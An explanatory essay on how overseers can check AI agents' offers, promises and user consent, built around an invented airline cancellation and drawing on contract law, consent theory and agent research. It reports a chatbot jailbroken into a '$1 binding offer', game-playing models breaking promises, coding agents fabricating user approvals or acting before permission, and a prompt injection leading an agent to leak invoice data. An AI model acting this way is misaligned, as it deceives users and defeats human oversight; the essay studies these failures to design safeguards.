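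An American case shows why the passenger's knowledge matters in the third check. In *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* (1957), a shop advertised a fur stole for $1, "first come, first served". Lefkowitz arrived first, but the shop refused to sell to him because of a house rule, not mentioned in the advertisement, that only women could buy. The court held that the advertisement was an offer and that the shop couldn't add a condition after he had accepted. A $300 limit on vouchers, written in instructions that only the agent sees, is much like that house rule. If the agent exceeds the limit, the airline probably can't use that fault as a good reason to refuse the passenger her $420, though it still has to fix it.

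### Whose offer it is

A program can't be a party to a contract, so the law has to connect its messages to a person or company. In the United States, the law does this mostly through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it.

*Automated transactions; contracts*, the Massachusetts General Court's version of Section 14, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one if the person takes a step that she is free to refuse and that she knows, or has reason to know, will cause the program to complete the transaction.

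In the invented airline case, the passenger had reason to know that typing "ok" would make the agent cancel her booking, but it is much less clear that she had reason to expect a voucher instead of a refund. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, so it doesn't settle whether she accepted a voucher or a refund.

UETA also lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose the passenger taps "$420 voucher" when she meant to choose the refund. If the airline's agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo it by promptly telling the airline and returning the voucher, provided she hasn't used it. The airline can't exclude this rule in its terms. A confirmation screen would give her a chance to correct the error, but the rewritten log in the invented case doesn't include one.

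Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, set out in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2010), a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* define an electronic agent as any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record without a person reviewing it at the time, which includes a language-model agent. The Act only removes an objection to the contract, so the overseer still needs another rule to establish whose action it was.

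The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted such a rule in 2024 in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for countries to enact. Article 7 attributes an automated action to a person by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system to take it. The guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists evidence that can identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

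Article 7 doesn't require anyone to determine the user's state of mind, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. An airline that rents its model from another company would normally still be the user. Any claim it has against the supplier is separate.

Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the passenger can't rely on the agent's action if the airline could not reasonably have expected it and she knew, or should have known, that the airline didn't expect it. If the agent offers a $42,000 voucher for a $420 ticket, the airline could probably refuse to honor the offer. If the agent offers $450 by mistake, she has no reason to suspect an error, so the airline couldn't use Article 8 to refuse.

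When both parties use programs, it is harder to say what either of them knew. The Model Law left this question to judges, although a rule was considered. Singapore's Court of Appeal had already faced it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. It found that he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake, and held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades.

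Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

Liu calls attribution "settled law" and argues that the open question is the evidence. This is broadly right about who answers for an agent's message, but UNCITRAL's guide distinguishes attribution from liability, and an airline can be responsible for a message that was never an offer.

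### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but didn't get it.

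Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation, which required five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, as a company dealing with a customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
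3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and had no reason to trust one part of the website over another.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, in Canadian dollars. (The ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so the award seems to be $10 short.)

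The tribunal did not treat the chatbot's words as an offer, and they read more like a statement of policy. The difference can change what a customer receives. Suppose an airline's agent tells a passenger that cancelling costs $90, when the fee is $120. If she accepted an offer to cancel for $90, the airline owes her the extra $30. If the figure was a negligent misstatement, she has to show that she lost something by relying on it, which is difficult if she would have cancelled anyway. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. An overseer who finds a false statement should therefore record what the passenger did next and whether she had other options.

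Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. Air Canada also wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. The tribunal refused because Moffatt denied accepting the coupon and the airline had no evidence of acceptance.

The *Moffatt* decision isn't a strong precedent. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

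### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, Chris Bakke instructed a chatbot on a California car dealership's website to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot agreed and said this was a legally binding offer. Bakke published the exchange but did not get the car.

A text search would count the chatbot's message as an offer, and its terms are definite. Under the objective test it is not an offer, because Bakke had told the chatbot what to write and knew that nobody sells a new Tahoe for a dollar. Lucy had no comparable reason to doubt Zehmer. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law would probably lead to the same result in countries that have enacted it.

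The overseer has to read the whole conversation to reach this answer, because the message containing the supposed offer looks much the same whether or not the customer dictated it.

### Two ways of recognising a deal

When agents represent both sides, they may exchange hundreds of messages that nobody reads. Two experimental marketplaces handled this differently.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which some agents represent customers and others represent businesses. The agents have five possible actions: searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying and fetching new messages. They can discuss food and prices in ordinary language, but they make offers through structured order proposals and complete transactions by paying. Proposals and payments are labelled by message type, so an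 overseer can count offers and completed deals.

The chat still matters. If a restaurant's agent writes that parking is free, but its order proposal lists only the food and the price, someone may have to decide whether free parking was part of the deal. A formal acceptance also doesn't show that the customer's agent compared the alternatives. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

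In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let its model Claude buy and sell real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The agents negotiated on Slack, a workplace chat service, without following a set protocol or asking their owners to approve anything. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one, the seller's agent suggested about $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's agent proposed $55, and the seller's agent countered with $65. The buyer's agent answered "$65 it is!", which matches the last offer.

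In Project Deal, the agents had to "draw up the deal and confirm the trade" after reaching agreement, whereas in Magentic Marketplace the offer itself is formal. An overseer of Project Deal would compare the written deal with the conversation, ignoring remarks that weren't terms, such as the story about moving into a new home that one agent invented while arranging a day out with a dog.

Whether an acceptance led to a real exchange depended on the setting as well as the words. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and the agents completed 782 transactions in total. Only one copy was real, and the employees didn't know which until the end. If an agent wrote "$65 it is!" in one of the other three, nobody had to hand over a bike.

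UETA has covered contracts between two programs for more than 25 years, so Anthropic's conclusion that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is too strong. The rules are less helpful when an agent buys something its owner never wanted, as when one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

An airline could let its agent talk freely but have separate software issue every offer, with a price, a deadline and a reference number. The airline would have to tell passengers that only the software's offers count, because otherwise a passenger might reasonably take the agent's own words as an offer.

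### Whether agents keep their promises

Unlike an offer, a promise doesn't need an answer. Courts usually enforce a promise only if the other party gave something in return or relied on it. If an agent promises a $50 goodwill payment to a passenger who has already flown home, the airline may have no legal duty to pay it. The overseer should still record a broken promise if the money doesn't arrive.

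Project Deal reveals little about whether agents keep promises, because people delivered the goods. Games provide some evidence. In Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero, a 2022 system that combined a language model with a planner, played it against people. Its designers based its messages on its planned moves so that it would be largely honest.

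Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Deception* that Cicero broke promises anyway. In one game, it agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with a human player and explained that it had expected the player to attack first. An agent's message can match its plan when the agent sends it, but the planner can still choose something else on the next turn. Such a promise is sincere under the mental-state standard but broken under the public-commitment standard.

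Alex Duffy (2025) had language models play Diplomacy for the publication Every. OpenAI's o3 won Claude Opus 4's support by promising a four-way draw that the rules didn't allow, then betrayed it. In Andon Labs' (2026) simulation of a vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money.

These are single episodes, mostly with older models, and the goal in each case rewarded breaking the promise. An airline can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will fail to keep a promise. It can instead list every "I'll" in the agent's messages, with the deadline, and look for the payment, email or call that should have followed.

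### Was the $420 voucher an offer?

In the invented case, the agent wrote "I could do a $420 voucher" and then "Shall I go ahead?". By itself, "I could do" sounds as tentative as the council's "may be prepared to sell". But the council asked its tenant to apply, while the agent asked the passenger for a go-ahead, so a reasonable passenger would think the airline had nothing left to decide.

The voucher was probably an offer. The agent was writing to her about her booking, the amount was definite, and she could see that she would be giving up the booking. The agent also had a tool that issued the voucher without anyone else's approval, which suggests that the airline had authorised it, though the overseer should check the limit. If the agent had written "I could ask about a voucher", that would not have been an offer.

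If the fare rules already entitle her to the $330 refund when she cancels, the agent was telling her about an existing right, and she doesn't need to accept anything to receive it.

Her "ok" came in time, but it isn't clearly an acceptance of the voucher. The log supports the agent's report that it "offered a voucher", but not that she accepted one. The airline would have trouble deducting the voucher from the $330, as Air Canada did with its coupon.

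The rewritten log contains a clear offer and a matching acceptance within the deadline, provided that the passenger was the one holding the phone.

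## Checking that the agent obtained consent

An agent can inform a passenger or make her an offer, but only the passenger can consent. The overseer therefore has to check both that the agent asked the right person a clear question and that this person answered yes to it.

Keiser (2022) points out in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that a promise obligates the person who makes it, while consent gives permission to the person who receives it. The passenger's consent releases the airline from its duty not to cancel her flight, but it does not remove other obstacles, such as a rule against cancelling after check-in.

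### Three accounts of consent

In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) compares consent to magic because a person can remove a barrier to someone else's actions just by deciding to. She treats consent as a state of mind. According to Keiser, Hurd identifies it with intending that the other person perform the act, while Larry Alexander identifies it with waiving the right to complain about the act. If consent is a state of mind, what a person says is only evidence that she has consented.

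David Owens and Tom Dougherty hold that consent requires communication, so the passenger gives permission by expressing it to the airline. She can do this without words. Manson (2016) argues in *Permissive consent* that many kinds of behaviour can express permission, which would include tapping a button.

A hybrid account requires both the state of mind and its expression. Philosophers don't always agree on who holds which view. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) read Dougherty as requiring both, and reply that he is right about promises but wrong about consent.

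The accounts differ on two hypothetical cases. In the first, a passenger wants her flight cancelled but tells nobody, and the agent cancels it without asking. In the second, a passenger types "yes, cancel it" but privately wants to fly.

| Account | Silent willingness | Insincere "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Consent | No consent |
| Communication | No consent | Consent |
| Both | No consent | No consent |

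The agent in the silent case got lucky, and sooner or later it will cancel the flight of someone who wanted to travel. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) describes Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. A person does wrong by acting without the other's real consent, and is culpable for acting without believing that they have it. On the state-of-mind account, the agent that never asked was culpable but wronged nobody, while the agent that relied on the insincere "yes" wronged the user but was not culpable.

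Under the hybrid account, neither passenger consented, so the account does not distinguish an agent that never asked from one that relied on a clear answer. Keiser objects to hybrid accounts for a similar reason and argues that states of mind and behaviour each matter independently, depending on context.

The communicative account is the most workable for an overseer, because it makes consent depend on something the log can contain. Somebody who thinks consent is a state of mind can still accept the rule "no signal, no consent" as a precaution. *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016) makes this point about American universities that require a clear yes before sex. Dougherty's *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* quotes one such policy, Yale's: "Consent cannot be inferred from the absence of a 'no'". By the same rule, a passenger who hasn't answered the agent hasn't consented,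 however long the agent waits.

Mistakes are harder to explain on the communicative account, as Singh notes. If the passenger typed "ok" in the wrong chat window, the airline did nothing wrong by relying on her message, but it should undo what it can once she explains.

### What makes a yes valid

In a 2026 University of Oxford podcast, the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan observes that people use "consent" to mean either a bare yes or a yes given with enough freedom, knowledge and capacity. An overseer should record the two separately, because a log can prove that a person said yes without showing that the yes was valid.

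| Condition | What to check | How it could fail in the invented airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Whether she knew what would happen and what it would cost | The $90 was hidden behind a "show more" link |
| Free | Whether she could refuse without threats or false pressure | The agent falsely warns that the refund disappears in one minute |
| Specific | Which action she agreed to | The agent treats a yes to cancelling as a yes to the voucher |
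| Current | Whether the yes still stood when the agent acted | She wrote "wait" before the agent cancelled |
| Given by someone entitled | Whether this person could permit this action | Her brother typed "ok" on her phone |

Singh's criteria also include mental capacity, attention, and honesty from whoever asks. He also raises the harder question of whether it is right to rely on consent from someone who is desperate. A stranded passenger who can't afford a hotel may accept the first voucher the agent mentions, and the log will contain a quick, clear yes.

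### The GDPR and the burden of proof

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, turns several of these conditions into legal requirements. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The recitals, which explain the law, rule out silence and pre-ticked boxes. Article 7 adds these rules:

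- The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.
- A written request for consent must stand apart from other matters and use plain language.
- The person can withdraw at any time, as easily as she consented. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.
- In judging whether consent was free, authorities must consider whether the company made a service conditional on data use that the service didn't need.

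These rules cover personal data, not flight cancellations. Even for personal data, consent is only one of several legal grounds, and an airline can usually process booking data because it has a contract with the passenger. It would be more likely to need consent to send the passenger's travel plans to hotel partners.

Still, an overseer can borrow the rule on demonstrating consent. Under that rule, a missing record counts against the airline, and the agent's statement that the passenger "agreed" is no substitute for that record.

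The airline can also collect too much data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who warned that the logs needed for accountability can become surveillance. An airline could film passengers to prove who typed "ok", but a $420 booking wouldn't justify the loss of privacy. The report also warns that an audit trail provides oversight only if somebody has the authority and the means to act on it.

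### A formal record of consent

Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, give software a way to represent consent. They write each instance as ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩:

| Part | Meaning | Invented airline example |
|---|---|---|
| G | The person who gives consent | The passenger |
| R | The party that receives it | The airline, through its agent |
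| N | The agreed terms: an authorisation and usually a commitment in return | The airline may cancel until 9 tomorrow morning, and will then issue a voucher |
| g | The receiver's stated goal | The passenger has a $420 voucher in place of her flight |
| t | The action that needs consent | Cancelling the booking |

If any part of an authorisation changes, the parties need a new one. The main example is Facebook's early photo-tagging feature, which allegedly stored biometric data without users' consent. In the model, the user lets Facebook scan a photo to suggest a tag. That authorisation doesn't cover storing biometric data, so storing it remains forbidden.

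An instance is always in one of seven states:

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties are still discussing terms |
| Deferred | They failed to agree |
| Active | They agreed, and the permission is in force |
| Unrealised | The permission expired before anyone used it |
| Renegotiate | One party withdrew |
| Honoured | Both parties kept to all the terms |
| Violated | Somebody broke at least one term |

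Apeiron and colleagues adopt the hybrid account, but in their model an insincere yes still activates the permission, so their version works much like the communicative account in practice. They argue that nobody could verify consent that existed only in someone's mind. Withdrawal also requires an outward act. A parent who lets a child take the car and then falls asleep hasn't withdrawn permission, and neither has a passenger who changes her mind without telling anyone.

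The model needs a deadline for the commitment. Without one, the receiver violates its commitment if it has acted and the goal isn't yet true. In the rewritten log, the airline cancelled the booking at 09:15:04 and issued the voucher at 09:15:05. A monitor that ran between those times would mark the consent "Violated", which is a final state, even though the airline did everything it agreed to do.

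The model also doesn't specify how the negotiation takes place. An overseer would still have to decide whether "ok" concluded the negotiation, and whether the passenger was free and informed. Apeiron and colleagues haven't yet tried the model in a working system or with users.

### Approvals the agent wrote itself

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list the worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five typos, then wrote that they were intentional and added "Please deploy". It published the draft. When Dwyer challenged it, the agent insisted that he had written those words (Dwyer, 2026, *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*).

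Dwyer (2026) collects further cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. In one, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" (save the changes to the project's history) and took its own question as the user's approval. Users describe more examples in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, including an agent that asked whether it should commit its work and then produced the reply "Yes, please commit", which the user had not typed.

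These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens, and the cause is unclear. Dwyer first blamed the software around the model, but people later reported similar behaviour in other products, often when a conversation was near the maximum length the model could handle.

An invented approval can look like a real user message in the text the model reads, and a log copied from that text will repeat the error. The overseer should match every approval to a message that the chat server received from the user's own session. If there is no such message, the user didn't approve anything. The overseer should check the "ok" in the hypothetical airline log this way before asking who was holding the phone.

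### Acting before the answer

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reports in *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests* that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn. The agent wrote in its visible reasoning that it was awaiting confirmation, but the user had no chance to refuse. It later explained its mistake in detail, but an overseer shouldn't treat that explanation as evidence, because models can invent explanations of their own behaviour.

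This failure is easy to find in a log, because the question and the tool call appear with no user message between them. The check must require a reply that came after the question, because otherwise the passenger's original request to cancel would satisfy it. The overseer must also confirm that the call changed something, since under the July version of MCP a first call may produce only the question.

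### Doing something the user didn't approve

An agent can get a user's genuine approval and then do something else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "approval laundering" in coding agents, where the software executes a different action from the one the user approved. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something unexpected.

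The overseer should compare every detail on the approval screen with the details in the tool call, not just the tool names. If the passenger approved cancelling her outbound flight and the agent also cancelled the return flight, both records may contain the same cancellation tool. An agent can also reuse an old approval after circumstances have changed, so the overseer should look for any relevant change between the approval and the action.

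A series of permitted steps can lead to a result that isn't permitted. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user sees a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary filename, and has no reason to refuse.

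To find this problem, the overseer has to trace where the file's contents came from and compare them with the user's original restriction, because no single log entry shows it.

### Approving without reading

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 107 answered questions about agents' permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so practitioners may be less careful than they say.

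Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. Careful readers would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users don't read the prompts, although it is often taken as proof. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 91.7% of legitimate requests and 55% of unsafe ones. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, these rates would give an overall approval rate of 91.3%. Rejecting every unsafe request would lower it only to 90.8%. An overseer can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall approval rate about whether the approvals prevent harm.

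In a single log, the best clue to whether someone read a request before approving it is usually how long they took. Someone who approves a long message one second after it appears hasn't read it, though a long delay doesn't prove that they have. A company can learn more by occasionally sending its own staff test requests that a careful reader would refuse.

An unread approval may still bind the user, like the clicks described earlier, but it is poor evidence of informed consent.

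### Taking the confirmation out of the agent's hands

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system (ACG) that prevents several of these failures. ACG puts a separate program, the mediator, between the agent and its tools.

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the mediator holds it.
2. The mediator identifies the exact action and gathers the relevant facts from trusted sources, such as the booking database. It follows rules that developers wrote in advance and doesn't use a language model for this.
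3. If a business rule forbids the action, the mediator blocks it, whatever the user wants. If a fact is missing, it looks the fact up or asks the user. Her answer supplies the fact but doesn't authorise the action.
4. The mediator writes the confirmation request, with the full details of the action and its consequences, such as a charge or a refund.
5. The user must reply exactly "CONFIRM". The mediator treats anything else as ordinary conversation.
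6. Just before acting, the mediator checks that the facts and permissions behind the confirmation are still current.
7. It uses up the confirmation and runs the held call once. A different action, or a changed consequence, needs a new confirmation.

In the invented airline case, cancelling and issuing the voucher are separate calls. ACG lets a user approve a defined group of actions in one reply, so the passenger might see this:

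```
Actions:       1. Cancel your booking
               2. Issue a $420 voucher
Consequences:  You give up your flight.
               No money goes back to your card.
               The voucher expires in one year.
Covers:        One use of each action
Reply CONFIRM to authorise exactly this.
```

The agent can't act in the same turn as its question, because the mediator is holding the call, and it can't change the action afterwards. Nor can it approve its own request, provided the mediator accepts replies only from the passenger's session and ignores any that appear in the model's text. These restrictions don't ensure that the passenger reads the screen.

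Wang and colleagues tested ACG on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. They counted a change as unsafe if it broke the company's policy or lacked adequate authorisation. Here are the results for the 50 airline tasks, comparing an ordinary agent with one that used ACG:

| Model | Tasks completed | Changes judged safe | Tasks with an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% to 80% | 78.3% to 100% | 8 to 0 |
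| GPT-5.6-Terra | 54% to 66% | 49.1% to 87.9% | 18 to 4 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 72% in both | 58.4% to 94.7% | 23 to 2 |

Across both sets of tasks and all three models, the number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8. In one task, a customer claimed that an earlier representative had approved a cancellation with a refund. The ordinary agent cancelled the ineligible booking, while the agent with ACG left it unchanged and passed the request to a human.

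Confirmation alone doesn't explain ACG's results, since ACG also checks business rules. AgentSpec, another system in the comparison, also required confirmation of the exact action, but 29 airline tasks still included an unsafe change, compared with 6 for ACG. Approval of the consequences seems to matter a good deal. For example, a customer who pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate may approve the payment without realising that she will lose the remaining $152. When Wang and colleagues removed the separate approval of such consequences, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18.

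These figures may be unreliable, partly because each task ran only once per model. Two instances of a language model judged safety, and a person settled their disagreements. Nobody told the judges which system they were reviewing, but they read the full conversation and could probably recognise the confirmation requests. The simulated customer also never gets bored, so the test doesn't measure how real passengers would respond.

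ACG needs fairly little computation. The agent used roughly 62,000 to 99,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per task, within the range of the other methods, and ACG made no extra calls to a model that checks actions. In the retail tasks, the completion rate changed little, falling by 2.6 percentage points for one model and rising by 1.8 for the other two. Setting ACG up is probably the greater burden, because developers must specify the facts, rules and consequences for every tool. If they don't specify that a voucher expires, the confirmation won't include it.

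### Showing the consequences

Hossain and colleagues tried to make approvals more informative. Their screen quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact action, and shows what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. For the auditor's file, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The user can open the log entries that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action safe or unsafe.

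Eighty volunteers each judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests. Each person saw one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

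Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts by consequence cut unsafe approvals by about another 8 points, but the uncertainty range ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. People also decided faster than with the full log. But when a violation depended on a chain of steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

Even with the best screen, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. Half of all requests were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably miss a larger share of them.

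The study assumed that the statements on the screen were correct. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software behind those statements detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. When the software could block actions, runs with unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When the record of events was incomplete, agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

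This suggests using software to stop clear violations and leaving people to judge the cases it can't decide. But a wrong statement on the screen could create a new danger by misleading people who trust it.

### The case against asking more often

When an agent does something its user didn't want, making it ask more often has drawbacks. Each extra question takes time and makes people less likely to read the next one. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent. In a study they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and most of the actions that overstepped had explicit human approval.

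Better screens still have drawbacks. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, and people respond as they did in Hossain and colleagues' study. If the company replaced short descriptions with consequence screens, people would refuse about 31 more unsafe requests but also about 580 more legitimate ones, and they would take about twice as long over a typical decision. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers, but not for looking up a fare.

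Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of unnecessary questions in 936 constructed cases where the user would answer at most four requests. ACG, which asks only for missing items that it can't work out from other answers, reached the right outcome safely in 91.7% of cases. The rate was 69.4% for a version that asked for every missing item and 37.5% for one that discarded all earlier approvals after any change. None of the three carried out an unsafe action, so in this test the extra questions left more legitimate work undone without improving safety.

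Letting people set rules in advance also has problems. In the study of 113 people, rules that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approval of each action or automated review. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act, which they had hoped to avoid.

An airline passenger faces far fewer requests than a developer, so she is less likely to tire of the agent's questions. But she has probably clicked through years of cookie notices, and Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that people accept familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit. The agent can look up the fee without permission, but it should ask her once, immediately before it does something she can't easily undo, and whenever her answer could change what it does.

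### What the passenger's "ok" authorised

Both of the agent's options, the refund and the voucher, involve cancelling the booking. Whichever one the passenger meant, her "ok" gave the agent permission to cancel, provided that she typed it. She had also already asked to cancel. She may have meant only "I've read that", but this is an unlikely answer to a direct question.

The customer's "ok" did not authorise the voucher in place of the refund. She may have meant the voucher, since the agent mentioned it last, but she may equally have meant the refund. The agent asked an ambiguous question and could have asked another to clear it up, so the doubt should count against the airline.

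| Question | Finding from the original log |
|---|---|
| Did she permit the cancellation? | Yes, if the "ok" came from her session and she was the one typing |
| Was that permission informed? | Not shown, because the log doesn't prove that she saw the $90 |
| Did she agree to the voucher instead of the refund? | Not shown |

On the state-of-mind account of consent, she may have consented to the voucher without making that clear. The agent would then not have wronged her, but it would still be culpable for acting without good reason to think she had chosen the voucher.

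The airline should now ask her which option she wants. If she never saw the fee, it should also offer to restore the booking or waive the $90. If she says the voucher is fine, she accepts it from then on, but her reply doesn't show that the agent had her permission when it issued the voucher.
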